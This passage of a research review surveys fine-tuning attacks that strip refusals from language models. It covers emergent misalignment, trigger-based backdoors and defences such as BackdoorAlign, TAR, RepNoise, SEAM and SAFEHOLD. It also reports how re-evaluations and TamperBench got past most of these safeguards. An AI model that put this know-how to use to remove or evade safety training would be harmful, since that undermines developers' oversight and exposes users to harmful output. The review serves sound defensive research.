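Here r is the rate before training and r′ the rate after. A rise from 50% to 75% scores 0.5, because it covers half the distance from 50% to 100%. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, scored 0.45 for deception and 0.28 for dangerous content, averaged over the training sets, while its refusal rate fell by only about four percentage points. Across all eight models, the average change in refusals ranged from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 3.8. Averaging over many kinds of question could hide a larger fall on the most dangerous ones, but none of these results resembles the near-total loss of refusals in Yang's experiments.

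Emergent misalignment is also much less reliable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and stopping training earlier usually avoided it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended on seemingly minor features of the data, such as the length of the answers. When Domingues and colleagues tested training on insecure code, the average score was zero on the eight standard questions from Betley's team, although discrimination increased on the wider test. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that larger models are affected more, but Domingues's team saw no clear relationship with size.

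Researchers have not agreed on a cause, but several results suggest that the narrow training draws on something already in the model, much as Shadow Alignment does. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a group of directions linked to a type of character the model can adopt. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced broadly misaligned replies from 27.7% to none. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations from before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would draw bad answers afterward.

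*Follow the Gradient* (2026) compared the weight changes that different training examples would produce. The changes from insecure code resembled those that would make the unrelated harmful replies more likely. In the best case, ranking examples by this resemblance placed a randomly chosen piece of insecure code above a randomly chosen piece of secure code 86.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

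It is unknown whether the Shadow Alignment models also became misaligned in this broader sense. Their replies to ordinary requests seemed about as good as before, so they probably did not often give harmful advice. But Yang's team tested for helpful writing and did not ask the kind of open-ended questions about power or humans that later exposed the problem in GPT-4o.

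## Defences when the provider runs the training

A company that offers hosted fine-tuning decides what training takes place, so its model's refusals only have to withstand the training it allows. The company can read the customer's examples, remove some or add its own, change the loss, test the result and decline to run it. It also handles every later conversation on its own servers. A developer who publishes weights gives up all of these options on release. Qi and colleagues pointed out this difference in 2023, after removing GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They also tried several of the provider's options on the same model.

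### Screening the data and testing the result

The simplest defence is to look for harmful examples and discard them. Qi's team ran three automatic moderation tools on their own 100 harmful pairs. OpenAI's public tool flagged 17 of the questions and 21 of the answers, Perspective flagged 4 and 17, and Detoxify flagged 6 and 27. GPT-4, working from the usage policy and a scoring guide, gave all 100 pairs the highest harm score, so a far better filter was already possible in 2023. But screening examples one by one can still miss harmful training data. It also requires the provider to inspect material that customers may have good reason to keep private.

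*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each training example would weaken a model's tendency to refuse and removes the most damaging ones. In one test on Llama 3.1, this cut compliance with harmful requests from 98% to 1%.

The provider can also test the finished model and withhold it if it fails. This works only if the test brings out the bad behaviour. Qi's team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave when a hidden trigger was present. The model gave fully harmful replies to 4.2% of ordinary test questions, not far above the original model's 1.8%, but to 63.3% of the same questions with the trigger added. GradShield has the same weakness, because it filters data only after a model has failed a safety test, and Hu's team assumed that the test was reliable.

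### Mixing in safety examples

A provider that can't find every harmful example can add safety examples, which show the model refusing. Qi's team mixed safety examples from a set published by Bianchi and colleagues into three kinds of customer data. The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training, with the number of added safety examples in brackets.

| Customer's data | Before training | None added | Few added | More added | Most added |
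|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 72.1% (10) | 26.4% (50) | 23.0% (100) |
| 10 examples of obedience | 0% | 87.3% | 43.3% (3) | 40.0% (5) | 13.0% (10) |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 21.8% (250) | 19.7% (500) | 22.1% (1,000) |

Adding one safety example for every harmful one prevented most of the damage, but the model still gave fully harmful replies to about 76 of the 330 questions, compared with 6 before the attack. The second 50 safety examples reduced that number by only about 11. With Alpaca, 1,000 safety examples did no better than 250. Qi and colleagues suggest that a few written refusals cannot replace the original safety training, which also used reinforcement learning. They did not measure how the added examples affected the customer's own task.

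In later tests, the benefit of mixing in safety examples varied widely, apparently depending on what the customer sent. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 openly harmful pairs. With safety examples mixed in, the model still complied with 93% of harmful requests, compared with 98% without any defence. When they used a milder collection of harmful text, the same defence reduced compliance from 16% to zero.

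### A secret prompt

Plain mixing gives the model contradictory lessons, since some examples show it answering harmful questions and others show it refusing very similar ones. *BackdoorAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) separates these lessons with a method called Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment, which uses the backdoor technique for defence. The provider puts a secret string of 150 random tokens in front of each safety example but leaves the customer's examples unchanged. The model learns to refuse harmful questions when the string is present. Once the model is in service, the provider adds the string to every conversation, hidden from the customer.

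The researchers tested this with 100 harmful examples and only 11 safety examples. They counted an attack as successful whenever a reply contained no stock refusal phrase.

| Attack success rate | Llama 2-Chat, 7 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| After the attack, no defence | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| 11 safety examples, no secret prompt | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| 11 safety examples with the secret prompt | 3.6% | 14.9% |

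The same 11 examples protected both models much better with the secret prompt than without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful examples may even help, because they show the model what to do when the secret prompt is absent. General ability was about the same with and without the defence. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a set of science questions fell from 82.5% to 69.2% with the defence and to 69.8% without it, so nearly all of the loss came from the harmful training.

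The test somewhat favoured the method because the 11 safety examples covered each of the 11 categories tested. The results therefore don't show whether the protection, like Yang's attack, extends to a held-out category. In Hu's experiment with openly harmful pairs, the secret prompt reduced compliance only from 98% to 84%. The defence also relies on secrecy. Wang's team chose random tokens because a customer who guessed the string could train the model to ignore it.

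### Limiting change in the first tokens

The constrained objective that Qi and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025 changes the loss instead of the data. Harmful fine-tuning weakens safety mainly by changing the first few tokens of a reply, so the objective limits how far the customer's examples can change those tokens and restricts later ones much less.

For each token of a target answer, let rₜ be the probability that the model now gives the token, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The new loss is

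L(θ) = − Σ (2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log rₜ )

where the sum runs over the tokens, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and βₜ sets the strength of the limit at position t. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this multiplies the push towards each token by

2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ)

At the start of training, rₜ is 1, so the multiplier is also 1 and training proceeds as usual. The multiplier shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model. Suppose training has raised the probability of a compliant opening from 0.01 to 0.10, so that rₜ is 10. With βₜ at 2, the multiplier is about 0.02, and the push has almost disappeared. With βₜ at 0.1, the multiplier is still about 0.89. The researchers used larger values of βₜ for the first five tokens than for the rest.

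On Llama 2-Chat, ordinary training on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful replies to almost 90%, while training with the constrained objective kept it below 5%. The provider doesn't need to identify harmful examples or write safety examples to use this objective. But the constraint applies to every customer, including those with a good reason to change how replies open, such as wanting them to start with a line of code.

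### Antibody: weakening the pull of harmful examples

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, prepare the model before any customer data arrives and then change how it learns from that data. The preparation concerns the gradient, the direction and strength of the change that an example calls for in the weights. The researchers want harmful examples to produce small gradients. They take a set of harmful questions with compliant answers, call the model's loss on it H, and define

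S(θ) = H(θ) − min H(φ)

where the minimum covers all weights φ within a small distance of the current weights θ. S measures how much a short step could improve the model's ability to give harmful answers. The provider trains the model to refuse while keeping S small, which leaves it in a region where harmful loss is high but nearly flat. A harmful example then gives the training little slope to follow.

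Small gradients can still add up over many updates, so the second stage gives each customer example a weight. For a question x with target answer y, the program calculates

s = log( p(y | x) / p(refusal | x) )

where the refusal is a generic one. A safety-trained model finds a refusal relatively likely after a harmful question, so harmful examples get low scores. The program then turns the scores in each batch into weights that add up to 1. In a hypothetical batch of two, a harmless example with a score of 2 and a harmful one with a score of −2 would get weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, and the model would learn almost entirely from the harmless one. During the preparation, the researchers also train the model to keep refusing after a simulated step of harmful training, so that the scores remain useful if some harm gets through.

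The researchers tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 1,000 training examples, 80% school mathematics and 20% harmful. A moderation model flagged 23.9% of replies to 699 malicious questions after ordinary training, 13.0% with the flat region alone, 4.4% with the weights added, and 1.2% with the complete method. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 10.9% to 15.1%, perhaps because less of the training went to harmful answers.

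Antibody did less well when the customer's task was following general instructions, which is the closest of the four tasks to what a chatbot does. The moderation model flagged 24.2% of replies with Antibody, compared with 39.5% after ordinary training and 11.4% with an older defence called Lisa. This was a single run with five times as many passes through the data as for the other tasks, so the reason for the weaker result is unclear.

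A more serious limit is that the weights only compare examples within a batch and always add up to 1. If every example is harmful, the program has no harmless ones to favour, and the batch keeps its full influence. Nguyen and colleagues tested data that was up to 25% harmful, whereas all of Yang's 100 examples were answers to forbidden questions. Only the preparation stage would offer much protection against a customer who sent a set like that.

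### SAFEHOLD: training on refusals at every update

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* introduced SAFEHOLD in November 2026, a defence designed to work even when all of the customer's data is harmful. It also addresses a possible weakness of defences that protect only the start of a reply. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. For 32 of them, the model still assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to a refusing opening, but in 22 of those cases it began to refuse and then produced harmful content.

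The provider chooses eight harmful questions and one standard refusal before seeing any customer data. At every update, the training program minimises

L = L(customer) + 0.6 × L(anchor) + 1.0 × L(path)

The first term is the ordinary loss on the customer's example. The anchor term is the KL divergence between the current model and the original at the first token of a reply to the eight questions, so it grows as the model's first-token probabilities move away from the original's. The path term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the whole standard refusal, which teaches the model to finish a refusal as well as start one. All three terms contribute to the same update, so any update from a harmful example also includes some training in the opposite direction.

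The researchers trained five models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 300 harmful pairs for 600 updates. They then tested the models on three sets of requests for harmful code. The table gives the models' average compliance rate.

| Training | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Original models, before the attack | 52.0% |
| No defence | 95.1% |
| Anchor term only | 71.9% |
| Path term only | 43.3% |
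| Anchor term and first token of the refusal | 61.7% |
| Full SAFEHOLD | 23.1% |

Attacks succeeded nearly three times as often when the researchers kept the anchor but trained on only the first token of the refusal, instead of the complete refusal used in the full method. SAFEHOLD also left the models safer on average than they had been before the attack, though the original models complied with about half the requests. The results varied widely between models. Llama 3.2 complied with 6% to 16% of the requests, depending on the test set, and Mistral with 32% to 45%.

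Some of this success may depend on careful tuning. Doubling the weight of the path term from 1.0 to 2.0 raised one model's average attack success rate from 34.8% to 59.2%, and halving the weight raised it to 69.7%. The researchers compared these settings on the same three test sets that produced their main result, so the setting they chose may do less well on new questions. A provider would also have to choose a setting before knowing what a customer would send.

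The models refused only 2.7% of harmless questions on average, and they solved 48.4% of a set of ordinary programming problems, compared with 42.0% before the attack. This improvement is surprising, since the models were trained on harmful answers and refusals, and the researchers don't establish its cause. More importantly, all the customer data in these main experiments was harmful, so the results don't show how well a model with this defence learns an honest customer's task. They do show that refusals can survive training on harmful data and that general skills need not suffer.

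### What the defences cost, and why weight holders can ignore them

The measured losses on ordinary tasks are mostly small. Antibody averaged 63.5% over its four tasks, about a point above ordinary fine-tuning but 1.7 points below Booster, which gave weaker protection. GradShield usually stayed within two or three points of undefended training.

The extra computing time is easier to see. Antibody lengthened the preparation, which a provider does once per model, from 1 hour to 5.8 hours. It also lengthened each customer's training from 0.26 hours to 0.46. Nguyen and colleagues call the increase in customer training time minimal in one place and particularly concerning in another. The second description is fairer, since the increase is about 77% and recurs with every job. GradShield adds almost no computing time when a model passes its safety test. When a model fails, scoring the examples takes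 about as long as one more pass through the data, and the provider then has to train the model again.

Standard benchmarks could also miss a defence's effect on particular customers. Sorting news stories and solving mathematics problems rarely give a model any reason to refuse, but a security company might need a model to learn from examples that look dangerous out of context. Antibody would give those examples little weight if the original model tended to refuse them, and GradShield might remove them. The resulting model might then fail to learn the task the company paid for.

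None of these defences restricts someone who holds the weights and runs their own training. They can leave out the safety examples and the secret prompt, and use the ordinary loss in place of the constrained one or SAFEHOLD's. They have no reason to filter their own data or to withhold a model for failing a safety test. Only Antibody's preparation stage could remain in published weights. With that stage alone, the model still gave harmful replies to 13.0% of the test questions when only a fifth of the training data was harmful. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that defences of this kind may fail against longer training or larger steps.

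## Safeguards built into open weights, and how they fared under test

A published model keeps only the safeguards built into its weights. Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it survives deliberate changes to the model. Yang and colleagues had asked for tamper-resistant safeguards and for models that break when misused. Several teams have tried to build both, and some reported striking results. Other researchers got past most of the defences they tested, in some cases by doing little more than rerunning the developers' own attacks.

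### Self-destructing models

The idea of building safeguards into open weights predates Shadow Alignment. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) argued that licences, export controls and restricted access become much less effective once an attacker has a copy of the weights. They therefore wanted a last layer of defence inside the model. The original Llama later leaked online even though Meta had vetted the people who could download it.

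They called their approach task blocking. A blocked model should stay easy to adapt to desired tasks, but adapting it to a harmful one should take so much data, computing power and skill that an attacker would rather start from scratch. The name "self-destructing" slightly overstates this, since the model only has to be a poor starting point for the harmful task and can keep its other abilities.

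Henderson and colleagues tested the idea on a small BERT-type model, an older design used mostly to classify text. They wanted the model to stay good at identifying a person's profession from a text but resist learning to identify the person's gender. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusted the starting weights so that the simulated attacker did badly. This largely prevented the model from learning to identify gender and did not harm its performance on professions. Simpler training without the simulated attacks did not make gender identification much harder to learn.

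Gender identification is a single, precisely defined task. The later methods faced a much harder version of the problem, because the harmful requests that a chatbot should refuse cover any number of subjects, and answering them takes the same skills as answering ordinary questions.

### Turning harmful activations into noise

Ordinary safety training seems to leave a model's harmful knowledge in place and steer its replies away from it. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove the knowledge by changing the activations that a model computes when it processes harmful text. Their method, RepNoise, minimises

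L = L(harmless) + α × L(noise) − β × L(harmful)

L(harmless) is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. L(harmful) is the loss on harmful answers. Because it has a minus sign, training raises it, which makes the model worse at writing such answers. L(noise) measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise. The numbers α and β set the strength of the last two terms.

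The noise term is there because a model can become bad at writing harmful text while its inner layers still process that text perfectly well. An attacker then has little to repair. Let X be the harmful text, Z the activations in the middle of the model and Y the output. Information theory gives

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A later layer cannot recover what the earlier layers have thrown away. If the activations really were noise, the output could not depend on the harmful text at all, and an attacker would have to rebuild the missing structure.

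Rosati and colleagues also set out what a defence should achieve. An attack should need more training steps than the attacker can run, and the protection should cover harmful examples the developer never used. The model should keep its ordinary abilities, and honest users should still be able to fine-tune it. They attacked the 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples and updates of three sizes. The table shows the average score from a classifier that rates replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

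| Defence | Before the attack | After the weakest attack | After the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| More safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

In these results, the noise term accounted for nearly all the protection. Additional standard safety training gave none, and under the weakest attack the model with extra training ended up worse than the one without. This fits the finding by Ji's team that models with more safety training can lose it faster, although each score here comes from a single run.

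### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, returned to simulated attacks and applied them to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3. Their method, TAR (short for Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. It then looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

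Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack. L_TR is a loss that is low when the attacked model is still safe, and E is the average over different attacks. L_retain keeps the model useful by combining the ordinary loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the activations on that text. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ balance safety against usefulness.

In each round, the program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for up to 64 steps, and measures how unsafe the copy is. It then calculates which change to the copy's weights would make it safer, and applies that change to the original model. This is a shortcut, because an exact calculation would have to trace how each starting weight influenced all 64 steps, which would take far too much computing.

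The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a great deal. The obvious option is to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, but a model trained this way learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. The researchers did better when they trained the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token. In technical terms, they maximised the entropy

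−Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible token and the sum runs over all of them. It is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly, which amounts to guessing.

The main experiments tested for dangerous knowledge using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge close to what someone would need for biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers attacked the finished models in up to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps, and averaged the results. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge.

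| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | RMU, after attacks | General knowledge, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR kept the attacked models near the level of guessing, at a price of about 11 percentage points of general knowledge.

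TAR's results on refusals, which Shadow Alignment targets, were much weaker. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, the TAR model still complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3. Its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. The simulated attacks were longer than the 25 updates implied by Yang's stated settings, so their length alone does not explain the failure. Fine-tuning may restore compliance more easily than it restores knowledge of a subject.

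Booster, by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, is a lighter method that simulates a single step. It was designed for companies that offer hosted fine-tuning, but its protection lies in the weights and would remain in a published model. If h(θ) is the model's loss on harmful answers, Booster adds to the ordinary safety training a penalty proportional to

h(θ) − h(θ′)

where θ′ is the set of weights after one small step of harmful training. The penalty is the progress an attacker would make in that step. Suppose that the harmful loss is 4.0 in two versions of a model, and that a harmful step lowers it to 3.2 in one and to 3.9 in the other. The penalties are 0.8 and 0.1, so training favours the version in which the attacker gets almost nowhere.

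Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, describe how the program estimates the effect of the penalty. It computes the harmful gradient at the current weights and again after the simulated step, then adds the difference to the gradient from the safety data. The program then undoes the simulated step, so the model never keeps any harmful training. But one step measures the slope only near the starting weights, and an attacker who takes hundreds of steps soon moves the weights out of that region.

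### SEAM: making harmful training damage the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method meant to ensure that training a model to give harmful answers also makes it worse at everything else.

Let gₐ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. SEAM trains the model to minimise the cosine similarity between them:

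L_sd(θ) = (gₐ · g_b) / (‖gₐ‖ ‖g_b‖)

The dot in the numerator means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the products, and the double bars mean a gradient's length. The similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

An attacker lowers the harmful loss by moving the weights a small distance against gₐ, from θ to θ − ηgₐ, where η sets the size of the step. To a first approximation, this changes the ordinary loss by

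−η (gₐ · g_b)

If the gradients point in similar directions, this number is negative, so the ordinary loss falls and the attack does no harm to the model's other skills. If they point in opposite directions, the two minus signs cancel and the ordinary loss rises. For example, with gradients of length 2 and 1 and a step size of 0.1, one harmful step lowers the ordinary loss by 0.1 if the similarity is 0.5 and raises it by 0.1 if the similarity is −0.5. In the second case, further steps in the same direction do more damage.

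The approximation holds only for small steps near the starting weights. Both gradients change as the attacker updates the weights, and the formula doesn't guarantee that they stay opposed. An attack with few steps might also end before it damages the model much. SEAM therefore adds a term that raises the harmful loss at the start, so that the attacker has to reduce it further, and another that trains the model to refuse harmful questions. When Wang and colleagues left out the similarity term, attacks barely affected the model's general ability, so this term causes the self-destruction.

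One of their tests resembles Yang's test on held-out categories. They built SEAM into a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights using seven categories of harmful questions, then attacked it with examples from seven other categories. The table shows harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100, then the average score on four general tests.

| Size of each update | No defence: harmfulness, general score | SEAM: harmfulness, general score |
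|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0, 51.6 | 3.8, 50.9 |
| Smallest | 27.1, 51.9 | 11.7, 49.7 |
| 2.5 times as large | 78.5, 50.2 | 1.5, 47.7 |
| 4 times as large | 79.2, 49.1 | 0.0, 37.3 |
| 5 times as large | 79.6, 48.8 | 0.0, 33.7 |
| 10 times as large | 77.5, 48.9 | 0.0, 26.6 |

The strongest attack left a model that scored close to chance on some of the general tests. The weakest attack in this table narrowly succeeded by the rule the researchers use elsewhere in the paper, which counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its general score stays above 30. However, it had much less effect than it did on the undefended model.

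Harmless fine-tuning did not trigger the destruction. The protected model learned four ordinary tasks about as well as the unprotected one, and training it on 2,000 requests that sound sensitive but are harmless did not damage it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test very large models or attackers who train for one specific harmful task while trying to preserve the model's abilities. The second gap is serious because an attacker who ruins one copy can try again with another.

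### Repeating the developers' own attacks

Xiangyu Qi later examined RepNoise and TAR with another team in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025; first released in December 2024). The team used the protected models the developers had released and mostly kept to attacks the developers said their methods could withstand.

In their simplest test, Qi's team repeated the original attacks on RepNoise five times each, with the training examples shuffled. Training programs normally shuffle the examples, so two runs with the same settings give slightly different models, but the original tests had switched shuffling off. With the two larger update sizes, the worst of the five runs produced a model about as harmful as an attacked Llama 2-Chat with no defence.

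TAR fared no better. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks left the model scoring at chance on the biology questions and that the third raised its score to about 45%. Qi's team ran each attack five times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). The best result for each attack was above 60%, not far below the unprotected model's 70%. The original figures all lay within the range of the new runs, so the developers had measured correctly but too few times.

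Other small changes had similar effects. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' custom training software with a widely used program, attacks on both defences succeeded more reliably. After a minor adjustment to the training settings, an attack on TAR that had sometimes failed worked consistently. The team traced part of TAR's protection to the first few updates, which were so large that they damaged the model. Ordinary measures to keep training stable prevented this damage.

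TAR's score also depended on how the questions were asked and graded. The first released version scored 25% on the biology questions when the evaluators looked only at which answer letter the model gave the highest probability, but over 45% when they put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A second version no longer had this weakness, but it was so cautious that it responded poorly to harmless biology questions.

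These results cast doubt on whether either method had removed any knowledge. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on only 100 harmless examples largely restored its willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. Training the TAR model on biology text it was meant to retain brought back much of the knowledge that TAR was designed to remove. Neither dataset contained the missing material, so the models must still have had it.

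Qi's team also objected to the way TAR's developers had summarised their results. The version of the paper that they examined reported an average over 28 attacks and claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 training steps. Two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, and the developers' own figures showed that LoRA largely broke the safeguard. An average hides this. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two restore it to 65%, the mean is

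(26 × 25 + 2 × 65) / 28 ≈ 27.9%

which looks like success, though an attacker only needs one method that works. The later version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps and notes that protection against LoRA varies.

Qi and colleagues compared such research to the testing of safes, and did not conclude that it is pointless. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. They wanted developers of safeguards to state just as clearly which attacks a method can resist.

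### TamperBench

The disputes over RepNoise and TAR showed how much a defence's test results depended on who chose the attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied a common set of tests to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model to which other teams had added defences, including TAR.

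The researchers used nine kinds of tampering. Two imitate accidental tampering by an honest user who trains the model on harmless data, either by full fine-tuning or with LoRA. Two more use the same techniques with harmful data, as Shadow Alignment and Lermen's team did. One trains on harmful data in several languages, and three train the model to comply with particular styles of jailbreak. The last disturbs the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing the weights.

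For each of the 189 combinations of model and attack, a program tried 40 training settings. The researchers picked the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score by more than 10% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that started at 0.45 had to keep at least 0.405. Without this cap, the most harmful version of the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 fell from 59% on MMLU-Pro to 18%, and a model in that state would be of little help to a criminal. The cap is approximate because the team used only 560 questions, so chance alone can easily move a score by two percentage points.

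They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each reply from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and an answer scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. This makes StrongREJECT stricter than Yang's violation rate, but neither measure establishes whether an answer is correct, and StrongREJECT's scores come from a language model.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. One of them, a Mistral chat model, had scored 0.64 before any tampering, so it had less safety training to undo. Training a model to give in to one style of jailbreak was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data, the technique behind Shadow Alignment, was close behind at 0.82, and LoRA averaged 0.81.

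The team also ran a more limited test on two larger models, using LoRA and 64 harmful examples. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller version. Larger models seem to be more capable in an attacker's hands but no more resistant to the attack.

#### How the defences did

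Of the five released defences, only TAR clearly lowered the worst-case score, by 0.12. But even before any attack, it also reduced Llama 3's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to about 0.18. Part of this drop was due to formatting, since the model failed to give an answer letter in 22% of its replies. When another language model graded the full replies, the score rose only to 0.24.

This makes the 0.12 hard to interpret, because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, and a model that has lost much of its general ability will write fewer of them. The gap was wider under a second automatic judge, which gave TAR an average of 0.41 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. But some of that gap could also reflect poorer writing, and few developers would publish a model that had lost half its score on a general test. TAR was also designed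 mainly to remove knowledge, while TamperBench tested refusals.

Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences into three models themselves, using the settings each defence's developers recommended. Booster and three others left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on the Llama 3 and Qwen3 chat models. One of those three, SDD, was designed, like SEAM, to make a model's answers deteriorate during harmful training. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama 3 chat model and had no effect on the other two models. The remaining two defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 0.1 and still left them harmful, although at least one of these failures may have come from unsuitable training settings rather than the method.

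Some of the developers had designed their defences for weaker attackers. The researchers therefore tried an attack with at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful, and tuned Booster and a version of TAR to resist it. On the 8-billion-weight Qwen3, Booster lowered the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On the base version of Llama 3, it lowered the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. The version of TAR lowered the score of the Llama 3 chat model from 0.39 to 0.22. Under a full-strength LoRA attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every one of these tuned defences.

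The weakened attack resembles what might happen when an honest company fine-tunes a model on data with a few harmful examples. Booster's good result shows that a defence can do well against the threat it was built for, but the result has little bearing on Shadow Alignment because Yang's training set had no harmless examples.

#### Base models and chat models

Yang's team attacked chat models partly because those models already follow instructions. TamperBench includes base and chat versions of the same models, which allows a comparison. The table shows the average score the second judge gave after malicious attacks.

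| Model, with billions of weights | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 family, 1 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 family, 3 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 family, 8 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The two families show opposite patterns. In the Llama 3 family, the chat versions became more harmful than the base versions, and the difference was greatest in the smallest model. Both versions refused about equally often after the attacks, but the chat versions gave better answers. This supports the practical reason Yang's team gave for attacking chat versions.

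After tampering, the Qwen3 chat versions were less harmful than the base versions because they refused more often and gave poorer answers to harmful questions. Something in Qwen3's later training may make tampering slightly harder, but the study does not identify it. The advantage is modest. For the 4-billion-weight model, the main judge scored the worst case at 0.85 for the chat version and 0.89 for the base version, and an attacker can download either.

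### Whether partial resistance is worth having

All the defences so far are designed against attackers who train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) reported in May that they had bypassed both TAR and SEAM without training the model, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Resistance to harmful fine-tuning is thus an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also argues.

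None of this rules out the more modest aim that Henderson and colleagues had set in 2022, which was to make attacks more expensive. Whether a safeguard achieves that depends on how much it adds to the price. Suppose that a safeguard defeats 70% of attempts and that the outcome of each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

and an attacker needs 3.3 attempts on average. At one GPU hour per attempt, as in Yang's attack, the safeguard would add two or three hours.

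A thorough search would not cost much either. Forty trials as long as Yang's attack would take 40 GPU hours, or $120 at a hypothetical $3 an hour. Pretraining the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 took more than 4,600 times as many GPU hours, so even if a safeguard forced an attacker to run such a search, the attack would still be far cheaper than training a model from scratch.

A model's safeguards also have to be removed only once, because whoever removes them can upload the altered model for everyone else to download for free. A safeguard that would stop most people therefore achieves little if one person with more skill or patience publishes an altered copy.

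Partial resistance is more useful against accidents than against attacks. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service does not want to remove its refusals and will not try 40 settings to do so. In TamperBench, harmless training raised the undefended Llama 3 chat model's average score to 0.35, and one of the defences, CRL, held it to 0.26 without a noticeable loss on MMLU-Pro. This limited gain helps people who would otherwise weaken a model without knowing it. Qi and colleagues also regard protection against harmless changes as real progress, provided developers do not present it as security against attackers.

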